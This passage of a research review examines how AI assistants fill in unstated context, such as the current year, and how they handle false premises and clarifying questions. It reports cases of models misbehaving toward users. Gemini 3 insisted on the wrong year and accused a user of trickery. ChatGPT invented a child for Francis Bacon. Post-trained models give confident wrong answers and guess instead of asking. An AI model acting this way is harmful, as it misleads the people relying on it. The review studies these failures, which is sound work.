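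Measured behaviour only loosely matches these intentions. When asked to guess someone's race or income, GPT-4.1 Mini did so for nearly every question, although presuming good intent doesn't require such guesses. The later GPT-5 almost always declined. The first Model Spec also listed "Assume an objective point of view" as a default, yet of the three models that Cheng and colleagues compared most closely, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest on the assumptions they expected to cause sycophancy. Most of the other models in these studies, including Llama, Gemma and OLMo, come from developers that neither document covers.

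## What assistants assume about the date and other facts

The question "Who is the president?" leaves out the country and the year. People fill in the year without noticing, but a language model has no clock, so it has to infer the year from the prompt or rely on what training made likely. Base models have no settled answer to what year it is, but post-training gives them one, which is usually out of date by the time people use the assistant.

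### Why a base model has no single present

A base model learns from documents written over many years, often with no date attached. In each of them, "the president" means whoever held office at the time of writing. The formula for kinds of document works for years too. If *t* is the year a document comes from, then

*p*(answer|question) = Σ_*t* *p*(answer|question,*t*) *p*(*t*|question).

Suppose, hypothetically, that 45% of the documents that ask who the US president is come from Barack Obama's presidency, 30% from Donald Trump's first term and 25% from Joe Biden's. A well-calibrated base model would give Obama a probability of 45%, and greedy decoding would always produce his name, even though the answer in all the newest documents is Biden.

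The model may still have learned when each president held office, but the bare question doesn't include a date. In *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024), the probabilities Llama 3.1 8B gave to Trump and Biden as president shifted in line with their terms once the sentence included a date.

*Set the Clock*, an early study by Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), measured how far models' answers lag behind their training data. The team used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and scored each model's answers against the correct ones for every year. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers matched 2019 best. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the data contained less about recent years. That seems likely, since people keep writing about a year long after it ends.

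ChatGPT and Tülu 2, an assistant made from Llama 2, also did relatively better on older answers, so ordinary post-training hadn't fixed the problem. The team then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the correct answers for a single year, without mentioning any date in the prompts. They chose 5,000 questions that the model could already answer correctly within ten attempts when told the year, so the training mostly changed which facts it used and taught it few new ones. Its score on 2022 answers rose by up to 62%. A version tuned to 2010 scored up to 2.8 times as high on that year's answers as the original model, so training can also move the default year backwards.

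### Two tests for the current year

In August 2026, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared two ways of finding out what year a model takes it to be. One relies on grammar. After "In 1960 there", an English writer today continues with "was" or "were", but after "In 2060 there", the next word is more likely to be "will". The researchers tried each year in turn and added up the probabilities of the past forms ("was", "were") and the present and future forms ("is", "are", "will"). The model's implied current year is the first *y* for which

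*p*_*y*(past) < *p*_*y*(present or future).

This test suits base models because it only requires them to continue a text. Across 13 base models, the implied year differed from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for an older method that finds the month whose Wikipedia text the model predicts best. The cutoffs all fell in 2020 or 2023, so guessing 2023 for every model would have given an average error of just 1.15 years. But the test did separate the two groups, giving 2019 or 2020 for all five models with a 2020 cutoff and 2021 to 2024 for the eight with a 2023 cutoff.

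The implied year closely follows the training text. OLMo 2 trained first on a large web collection and then on a smaller selected one. Van Adrichem and colleagues sampled both and counted the verbs that follow phrases such as "In 2020 there". The verbs switched from past tense to present and future at 2020 in the first collection and at 2024 in the second. The 7-billion-parameter model's implied year shifted from 2022 to 2024 when training moved to the second collection, and it stayed stable through post-training.

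The other test uses ten wordings of a direct question about the year. The table gives the average answer, the standard deviation across wordings, and the probability the model assigned to the year it named.

| Model | Stage | Stated year | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Base | 2011 ± 15.0 | 6.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B | After SFT | 2023 ± 0.0 | 60.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Base | 2016 ± 3.8 | 5.7% |
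| OLMo 2 7B | After SFT | 2023 ± 0.0 | 52.5% |

The base models' answers depended on the wording of the prompt, and the models assigned low probability even to the year they gave. After SFT, the models answered 2023 for every wording, which was both the training cutoff and the most common year in the SFT data. Later stages of post-training changed little.

The two kinds of model received different prompts, which exaggerates the contrast. Post-trained models got instructions such as "As of today, what is the year?", while base models got text to continue, such as "Today, the year is". One base prompt, "Write a story. Story: The year is", could reasonably be continued with any year, but the matching prompt for post-trained models was an instruction to start the story with the current year.

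Another experiment avoids the problem by comparing fine-tuned models with one another on the same instructions. The researchers trained eight copies of OLMo 2 1B on SFT data in which they had shifted every year by a fixed amount. Each copy then gave an answer within a year of the shifted date, even when that date was 2223. Another copy trained on data that contained no numbers of 1000 or above, and therefore no years. It answered 2021 every time, with 19% confidence, while a copy trained on the unaltered data answered 2023 with 47.5% confidence. Learning to follow instructions may therefore be enough to make a model settle on one year, while the dates in the SFT data determine which year and make the answer more confident.

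Neither test shows which facts the model will use, so the team asked OLMo 2 about 18 facts that change over time, such as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics and the latest winner of the US presidential election. The base models gave a real but outdated answer 81% of the time and the current one, as of 2023, 4% of the time. They never declined to answer. The SFT models declined 54% of the time and gave the current answer 25% of the time. So a model can give the year as 2023, use verb tenses that fit that year and still name an earlier president.

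### Telling the model what year it is

Putting the year in the system prompt is the obvious remedy. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, and counted how often each test gave exactly the target year.

| Model | Stated year correct (%) | Tense-based year correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT with a year in the system prompt | 94.6 | 1.7 |
| OLMo 2 1B, ordinary SFT | 50.7 | 1.4 |
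| OLMo 2 7B | 100 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100 | 53.3 |

The 94.6% comes from a model trained with such a prompt during SFT. Without that training, the same model stated the right year only about half the time. In both cases, the prompt hardly affected its verb tenses, and the year they implied always fell between 2019 and 2030. Larger models didn't reliably do better, though Qwen3.5 27B had the best result for tense.

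An exact match is a strict standard for the tense test, and many of the target years would never appear in a real system prompt. But the same split could affect ordinary use. An assistant with a 2023 cutoff, told it is 2026, may repeat the year correctly and still describe the events of 2025 as if they hadn't happened yet.

The two kinds of year also appear to depend on different parts of the network. In OLMo 2 7B, a single direction in the activations at the year's last token controls the tense. Copying its value from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another changes the verb to match the first year. The researchers found no such consistent location for the stated year, because the tokens and layers that mattered changed with the wording of the question. Editing the weights to change one kind of year barely changed the other.

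### Wrong defaults in use

The forum post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, when asked the title question and told to answer in one word, said "Yes", usually with a probability near 100%. The model also answered that mammoths were still alive in December and that Adolf Hitler ruled Germany on 7 December. GPT-4.1 evidently didn't take "December" to mean the most recent December, which is how people understand a month given without a year.

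When asked, without a year, whether Germany's rulers on 7 December were Nazis, GPT-4.1 assigned 100% probability to "yes", but only 20% when the date was 12 December. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, so that date probably made wartime text more likely, which led the model to answer as if the year were during the war. This resembles a base model inferring the kind of document from a few words, but the post tested no base model, so its results can't show whether post-training caused the behaviour or failed to remove it.

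The post suggests undated training text as a cause, but notes that this doesn't explain why the older GPT-4o usually gave the human answer. A commenter proposed that a prompt demanding a one-word answer looks like an exam question, for which "Hitler" is a good guess. Others couldn't reproduce the results in Anthropic's Claude app, whose system prompt includes the date. Without a system prompt, Claude made the same mistakes on some of the questions. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning more often replied "Unclear" or "Year?".

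Time can't fully explain ChatGPT's answer about mammoths. In *Why does ChatGPT think mammoths were alive December*, a reply to the puzzle, ChatGPT correctly answered "No" for Neanderthals, steppe bison and several other extinct species. However, the post says those questions were about "last December", and if they used those words, they specified the year that the mammoth question left out.

Assistants can also keep using the wrong year after a user corrects them. Google's Gemini 3 had pre-training data only through 2024. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day before its release on 18 November 2025, its replies kept denying that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* recounts that the replies accused him of trickery until the model gained access to the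 internet. The newsletter post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model's reasoning treated an article about real events in 2025 as fiction.

Users had reported similar trouble with Gemini 2.5. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model attributed 2025 dates to a faulty system clock, apologised when challenged, and then said that 3 April 2025 was about a year away. In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, the model gave the date as 3 April 2025 but objected to a document that described events of January 2025 as past. In this single anecdote, the year the model stated differed from the year it assumed when judging tense.

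These incidents don't show how often assistants dispute the date, but the mistake is predictable. People can only use a finished model after its training data ends. Suppose a developer releases a model nine months after the cutoff and people use it at a steady rate over the next 18 months. The average question then arrives 18 months after the cutoff. Without a date in the prompt, the best guess at the current date is a year or two after the cutoff, but SFT trained OLMo 2 to name the cutoff year.

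### Side effects of a date in the prompt

Many chat templates now insert today's date automatically, including recent ones from Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (November 2026), Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh measured whether the date affects how models answer questions whose right answers don't depend on it. They gave six post-trained models 96 questions from each of four benchmarks on maths, programming, general knowledge and following instructions. They repeated each test with nine dates between 2024 and 2026, using greedy decoding and keeping all other settings fixed.

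Between two dates, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Total scores moved by only about 2 percentage points, because most of the switches cancelled out. SmolLM3, a small model, was the most sensitive on average. On the programming problems, 20.5% of its answers switched while its score moved by 3.5 points.

Most answers that change with the date probably change because any small disturbance can alter which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, not because the model is reasoning about time. Moving the date by a single day flipped 4.3% of answers, and changing the batch size (how many prompts the computer processes together) flipped 4.2%. Yet none of the eleven evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues checked fixes the date by default, so a researcher who repeats a test next week may send different prompts without knowing it. In safety tests on Llama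 3.2 3B, changing the date to another plausible one stopped 15% to 32% of previously successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) from working.

Implausible dates affected the Llama models differently. The team searched for the most disruptive dates in any year up to 9999, and one in the year 3846 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's general knowledge score by 36.5 points. Llama's template gives a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 directly above the current date, and the models often questioned the date and refused to answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, refusals made up 61% of the newly wrong answers on two benchmarks. An implausible year alone didn't cause such a large drop. With the day fixed at 14 July, no year from 1 to 9999 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on general knowledge or maths by more than 5.2 points.

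### Confidence before and after post-training

OLMo 2's confidence in its stated year rose about tenfold after SFT. Other facts show a similar pattern, and several studies have measured it on matched base and post-trained models. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. To score this, researchers sort answers into bins *B*_*m* by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

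ECE = Σ_*m* (|*B*_*m*|/*N*) · |acc(*B*_*m*) − conf(*B*_*m*)|,

where *N* is the number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in a bin. Zero is perfect.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base models and assistants from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice exam questions. The average calibration error was 6.2 percentage points for the base models, 19.3 for the assistants without a chat template and 22.0 with one, so about 83% of the increase was present without the template. The assistants were slightly more accurate than the base models, but their confidence had grown much more than their accuracy.

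The template also matters because it shows who is speaking. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's and asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked at short written answers to about 22,000 factual questions. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Post-trained models gave 10 to 35 times as many confident wrong answers as their base models. Part of this increase is expected, because the post-trained models were confident two to four times as often overall, including when they were right. The table gives a fairer comparison, the share of confident answers that were wrong, calculated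 from the study's counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Share of confident answers wrong, base (%) | Share wrong, post-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6 | 10.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7 | 23.5 |

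When a calibrated model is at least 95% confident, it should be wrong no more than 5% of the time. All five base models meet that standard, but none of the assistants do. Asking again often doesn't expose the mistake, since 68% of the assistants' confident errors recurred with the same wrong name in repeated sampling at temperature 0.7.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the weights rather than to the chat template, but their counts don't support this. In a separate test, Mistral 7B made 63 confident errors as a base model, 864 as an assistant without the template and 1,630 with it. So 51% of the increase appeared without the template, compared with 34% for Qwen3 8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B. The counts depend heavily on the set-up, since the same Qwen pair showed a 35-fold increase in the main test and a 10-fold increase in this one. Both the weights and the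 template contribute, and their shares may differ between written answers and multiple choice.

Answers to open prompts may narrow as part of the same process, with training concentrating probability on one response whether or not it is correct. Both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning seem to contribute. In one series of Llama 3.1 8B models, Huang's team found that SFT reduced uncertainty over the first token and preference tuning then widened the top choice's lead over the alternatives. *BaseCal* (2026), which compares OLMo 2 at successive stages, also cites evidence of overconfidence after both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Benchmark scoring may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Training for high scores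 therefore rewards guessing.

### False premises

A question can also contain a false assumption. The post about mammoths includes the question "What was the name of Sir Francis Bacon's third child?" Bacon had no children, but ChatGPT made up a daughter called Frances, with a birth date and a husband. A base model might well have invented a name too, because most questions like this in its training data are about children who existed.

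The evidence on what post-training adds is thinner here than for confidence. The closest comparison is *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), which examined attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The study inserted a misleading statement of the answer into questions for Llama 3.1 8B. Even in the base model, some heads carried the stated opinion towards the model's answer. In the instruction-tuned version, the ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model (0.116 against 0.051), while the heads that retrieve the answer itself had barely changed. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened an existing tendency to go along with the prompt. The result comes from one model, and an asserted answer is more explicit than a premise built into a question.

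In studies that tested only assistants, how well they handled false claims varied widely with the model and the wording. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), a GPT model rejected 84% of false premises, a Llama model 50% and a Mistral model 2%. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) varied how strongly a question presupposed a false claim, on a scale from 0 to 4. With reasoning switched off, gpt-oss-20b was accurate 72.7% of the time at level 0 and 15.5% at level 4. Medium reasoning raised its level 4 accuracy only to 29.6%. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy, also with medium reasoning, fell less, from 79.2% at level 0 to 63.3% at level 4.

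A model trained or prompted to challenge more premises may also reject true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that do better on questions with false premises tend to do worse on ordinary ones, because their fact-checking is weak. Benchmarks obscure this problem because false premises are far more common in them than in the questions people normally ask. Suppose 5% of questions have a false premise, and a checker catches 80% of those but also objects to 10% of the sound ones. It then objects correctly to 4% of all questions and mistakenly to 9.5%, so about 70% of its objections are wrong. Gemini 3 made this kind of mistake with Karpathy when it treated the true date as a false premise.

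## Guessing, stating an assumption or asking

When a prompt leaves out a detail, an assistant can fill it in silently, answer and state what it assumed, or ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" The answer differs between the United States and Britain. An assistant could give the American date alone, give it and add that it applies to the United States, or ask which country the person means.

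The standard reply to "Hello" is a clarifying question, "How can I help?" This is sensible because any specific guess about what the person wants would almost certainly be wrong, and the question adds little effort, since they would have to explain anyway. Assistants ask far less often when the prompt contains a task.

### When a question is worth its cost

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use decision theory to put a value on a question. If *h* is the conversation so far, the value of asking question *a* is

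*V*(*a*|*h*) = E_*o*[max_*y* E[*U*(*y*)|*h*,*a*,*o*]] − max_*y* E[*U*(*y*)|*h*].

Here *U*(*y*) is how useful response *y* would be to the person, and *o* is their answer to the question. The first term is the expected usefulness of the best response once the answer is known, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the expected usefulness of the best response available now. An assistant should ask the question when *V* is greater than *c*, the loss in usefulness from the extra turn.

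A clarifying question has no value if its answer wouldn't change the response, however uncertain that answer is. Suppose someone asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The type of wood in the table usually hardly matters, but it could matter more than the food if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

In this invented example, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and having to reply to a question subtracts 0.1. The most likely reading of the prompt has probability *p*, so a silent guess scores *p* on average, and asking first scores 0.9. If the assistant states its assumption, a person who meant something else can correct it. The correction subtracts *k*, which includes the time spent on the wrong answer, so stating the assumption scores 1 − (1 − *p*)*k* on average. The table uses *k* = 0.15 for a short answer and *k* = 0.8 for a long report.

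| Probability of the most likely reading | Guess silently | Ask first | State assumption, short answer | State assumption, long report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

For a short answer, such as a date, stating the assumption is best in every row, because a wrong date takes only a moment to read and correct. For a long report, asking is better than stating an assumption when (1 − *p*)*k* > *c*, which here means *p* is below 87.5%.

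The example assumes that the person notices a wrong assumption. If they don't, stating it is worth no more than guessing silently. The comparison also depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a wrong answer is worth −1 instead of 0, a silent guess that is 95% likely to be right is worth 0.90, the same as asking.

### Why training favours guessing

The rule covers a whole conversation, but in preference tuning, raters usually judge one response at a time. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this teaches models to guess. In the example, a guess with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.7 on average from a rater who can check it. A question might earn nothing, because the rater never sees the better answer it would lead to. With these rewards and β = 0.1, the reward formula for preference tuning would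 multiply the odds of guessing rather than asking by about 1,100. Real raters probably give good questions some credit, so the effect should be smaller.

Herlihy and colleagues tested GPT-4 with simulated users who wanted film recommendations. Each user had up to four requirements but might mention only some of them. GPT-4 mostly recommended films straight away, even when the request included at most one requirement. Clarifying questions scored zero on the first turn because they recommended nothing, but for the vaguest requests they led to much better recommendations on the second turn. Guessing didn't save the user any reading either, because direct answers to the vaguest requests were longer than any other kind of response.

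Telling GPT-4 to check whether it had enough information changed little, but telling it to ask about important missing factors improved the recommendations. For the vaguest requests, it often asked more than three questions at once. The simulated users answered them all, which real people might not do. The study compared prompts for one finished model, so its explanation for why GPT-4 guesses remains a conjecture.

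In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly. They used 300 conversations between people, 100 each about emotional support, English lessons and charitable donations. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write an alternative, given the conversation up to that point. The human supporters checked what the other person meant in 3.1% of their messages, while GPT-3.5 never did in that role. The human teachers checked in 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for GPT-3.5.

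The team then trained Mistral 7B with SFT, followed by preference tuning, and saved ten versions during each stage. They scored how well the model's questions and acknowledgements matched the places where people had used them, correcting for chance. SFT had no clear effect on this agreement, but the agreement fell as preference tuning went on, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. One possible reason is that questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred responses in the preference data and 18.4% of the rejected ones.

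The evidence is weaker for clarifying questions. Mistral's messages contained requests for further information 20% of the time after SFT and 16% after preference tuning. Its rate of clarifying questions was 0.5% before preference tuning and 0.9% after, which is too low to show a trend. In a separate set of Llama models, preference tuning reduced the rate of questions and acknowledgements by an average of 7% or 12%, depending on the method. These results support the claim that preference tuning reduces questions in general. They don't show how often a base model would produce questions, because the main comparison started from a model that had already been through SFT.

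When prompted to ask more questions, GPT-3.5 overcorrected. In the emotional support conversations, it asked for further information in 42% of its messages, compared with 28% for people. The few clarifying questions it added matched the human ones no better than chance.

### Recognising a gap without asking

A model can apply the rule only if it detects that something is missing. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, tested this mainly on base models. Their dataset, DUST, has 2,123 pairs of sentences such as "Don't spend too much" and "Don't spend too much cash". They put each pair into a short text that labelled one sentence as underspecified and the other as more specified. A model passed if it gave the text a higher probability with the correct labels than with the labels swapped.

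Random guessing would score 50%. GPT-2 XL scored 53%, OPT 13B 55%, Llama 2 7B 65% and Mistral 7B 74%. So some base models can detect underspecification without post-training, at least when the text draws attention to it.

A second experiment didn't mention underspecification. After "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope", a good model should assign about equal probability to a continuation where Danny has the telescope and one where Andrei does, while after a clearer version of the sentence it should strongly prefer one of them. But the models' preferences were no weaker after the ambiguous sentences than after the clear ones. The models also often preferred the wrong continuation after a clear sentence, so the problem may be a general difficulty with this kind of inference.

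Su and Cardie found a similar gap in ten post-trained models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 14B. They used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which people had labelled ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when asked to answer the questions, they typically did so more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, on about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

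The word "knowing" in the paper's title is a slight overstatement, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would identify all the ambiguous ones. The set-up also discouraged clarifying questions by telling the models to answer. Even so, the models' answers seldom reflected the ambiguity they reported when asked about it.

Adding Wikipedia passages to the prompt made clarifying questions even rarer. The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but they didn't help the models recognise ambiguity. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question can be answered. For example, a model can use a passage about the American series to give a confident date, even though the passage doesn't show that the person meant that series.

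All of these models are at least a generation old. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* provides newer evidence from research agents. It sorted each run on an incomplete question by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption or gave no sign of noticing the gap. The table shows the results when all the important details were missing. Each range covers three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked (%) | Stated an assumption (%) | No sign of noticing (%) |
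|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu 8B | 0.2 to 1.0 | 12.6 to 51.0 | 48.0 to 87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6 to 18.1 | 7.6 to 32.6 | 54.7 to 74.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5 to 2.0 | 6.0 to 18.0 | 80.0 to 92.8 |

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification much more often than the other two agents, but mainly when the wording looked incomplete. It asked in up to 9.5% of runs when a vague phrase replaced a technical term, such as "a fungus" for a particular species, but in at most 1.7% when only the scope was missing, such as the period or the patient group. Missing scope is probably harder to notice because the question still reads as complete.

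Removing all the important details from the prompts lowered the reports' scores by 26% to 65%. One question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu's report focused on people coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The citations were no less accurate than before, so checking the sources would not reveal the problem.

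In three of four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it showed no sign of noticing the gap. This may be because agents stated assumptions mainly when the gap was serious. The study also scored the reports as they stood, whereas in practice a stated assumption helps because someone can read it and correct it.

### What happens over several turns

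In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found that models often fail to recover from an early guess, even when the user supplies the missing details later. They took 600 complete instructions for six tasks, including programming, database queries and school maths, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn.

In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the first message is "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and the last one adds the melting. A model that answers before that last message will probably say three hours, since 60 divided by 20 is 3. The right answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt every hour and he gains only 12.

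Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instructions arrived piece by piece. The rewording involved in splitting them explains little of the drop, because models given all the pieces at once scored 95% as high as with the original instructions. Strong models lost about as much as weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its original performance, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%.

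Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The near-best score (the 90th percentile) fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. So the models could often still do a task, but success depended much more on chance.

Early answers are a likely cause, because everything an assistant writes, including any details it has made up, becomes part of the prompt for its next turn. Laban and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on their earlier attempts and confused their own assumptions with the user's requirements. An assistant that first answers "three hours" may keep to that answer, just as a base model tends to keep to the kind of document it has started.

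GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it received the complete instruction at once and 59.1% when the instruction was split across several messages. Adding a final message that restated everything raised the score to 76.6%. Setting the temperature to 0 did not make multi-turn results consistent.

Some features of the simulation affect these figures. The simulated user revealed no more than one piece per turn, so an assistant that asked for all the missing details at once would still have had to wait for them. Real users may also leave out less. But in a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces still caused the problem.

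*Found in Conversation* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to wait for all the parts of an instruction before answering. Each model's final answers were trained on its own responses to the complete instructions. Llama 3.1 8B's score on instructions split across turns rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. It rose almost as much, to 70.1%, when Llama itself wrote the training replies for the earlier turns, so the gain didn't depend on examples from a stronger model. Much of the original drop in score on split instructions therefore came from answering too early rather than from a lack of ability.

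### Reasoning about "hi" and unanswerable questions

A model that reasons before it replies may notice that a prompt is missing something, but it may also reason at length without acting on what it finds. In May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison typed "hi" into Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning (*Saying "hi" to Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning*, 2025). The model wrote 56 sentences of reasoning, then replied, "Hi there! How can I assist you today?" In its reasoning, it went through about ten versions of the greeting and repeatedly considered whether it needed a medical or legal disclaimer.

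The system prompt probably contributed, since it was far longer than the user's message and included instructions to explore questions thoroughly through analysis, reassessment and backtracking. Given the same greeting, Qwen3 8B wrote about ten short sentences of reasoning before replying. These are single runs of models from early 2025, so they can't show how current reasoning models respond to greetings.

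Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, measured the same kind of excess on questions that have no answer. They removed a necessary number from 582 school maths problems. If *F*(*P*, *Q*) is the set of valid answers to question *Q* given the facts *P*, then removing fact *P*ᵢ creates a missing-premise problem when

|*F*(*P*, *Q*)| = 1 and |*F*(*P* \ {*P*ᵢ}, *Q*)| ≠ 1.

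The complete problem has exactly one answer, and the altered version has none or several. The ideal response is short and points out what is missing. The table gives the average response length in tokens and how often each model declined to answer the altered problems or asked for the missing information.

| Model | Reasoning model | Length, complete problem | Length, missing number | Declined or asked (%) |
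|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | No | 246 | 219 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o | No | 212 | 202 | 46.9 |
| o1 | Yes | 348 | 838 | 55.7 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | Yes | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5 |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, while the other models wrote slightly less. The two Qwen models are the most useful comparison because they share a base model but differ in post-training. The one trained on DeepSeek-R1's output wrote about ten times as much as the other on the altered problems and declined or asked about half as often. Reasoning doesn't always have this effect, though, since o1 declined or asked more often than any other model in the table.

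Reasoning models often noted early that information was missing, but then kept rereading the problem and guessing what the user meant. When asked "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 used thousands of tokens and answered 2. Su and Cardie found a similar pattern, but here the model recognises the problem in the same response in which it answers the question. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) calls this failure the detection-to-abstention gap.

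Later reasoning models still have the problem, though the newer evidence doesn't show that it is as severe. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026) tested seven of them, and all were worse than people at declining to answer unanswerable questions. They reasoned for at least as long on these questions as on answerable ones. Their reasoning should have been shorter, because a model can stop as soon as it finds that something is missing.

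*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trains models to respond to a missing premise by asking for it, giving an answer conditional on it, or declining to answer. With reinforcement learning that rewards these responses, several families of models handled missing premises better and stayed competitive on complete problems. But the training covers only a single reply, so a model is rewarded for asking without ever having to use the answer.

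### Learning what to ask

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model on whole conversations, so that a question earns a reward only if its answer improves the final result. They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant, Qwen3 8B, questioned a simulated user who could see the full description but had instructions to reveal only what the assistant asked about. The assistant then wrote its own description. If *H* is the set of hidden details, its reward was

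*u*_rec = (1/|*H*|) Σ_{*i*∈*H*} χᵢ(*y*),

where χᵢ(*y*) is 1 if the final description *y* includes detail *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of hidden details that the assistant recovered. It depends on the end of the conversation, which avoids the problem with rating one response at a time.

On new requests, with one question allowed for each hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one 78.2%. When they couldn't ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, respectively. Training had therefore improved the model's questions without improving its guesses about what photographs tend to contain.

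The team then tested both models with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The table gives averages per round. The last two rows show how much more similar the description and the image were to the original after the questions, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

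| Measure | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time (seconds) | 534 | 440 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

People who used the trained model answered fewer questions, finished sooner and got about twice the improvement. But both improvements were small in absolute terms, and the study didn't measure whether people were happier with the images. The trained model's questions were longer and needed longer answers, so participants exchanged more words with it.

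In the experiment with people, the assistant asked a question on every turn until the participant chose to stop, so the experiment tested which questions to ask but not when to stop asking. When the trained model decided when to stop, in tests with simulated users, it usually stopped too soon, and the share of details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than when it asked a fixed number of questions. The reward included no penalty for asking, so training improved the value of the questions, *V*, but didn't teach the model to weigh that value against the cost of asking, *c*.

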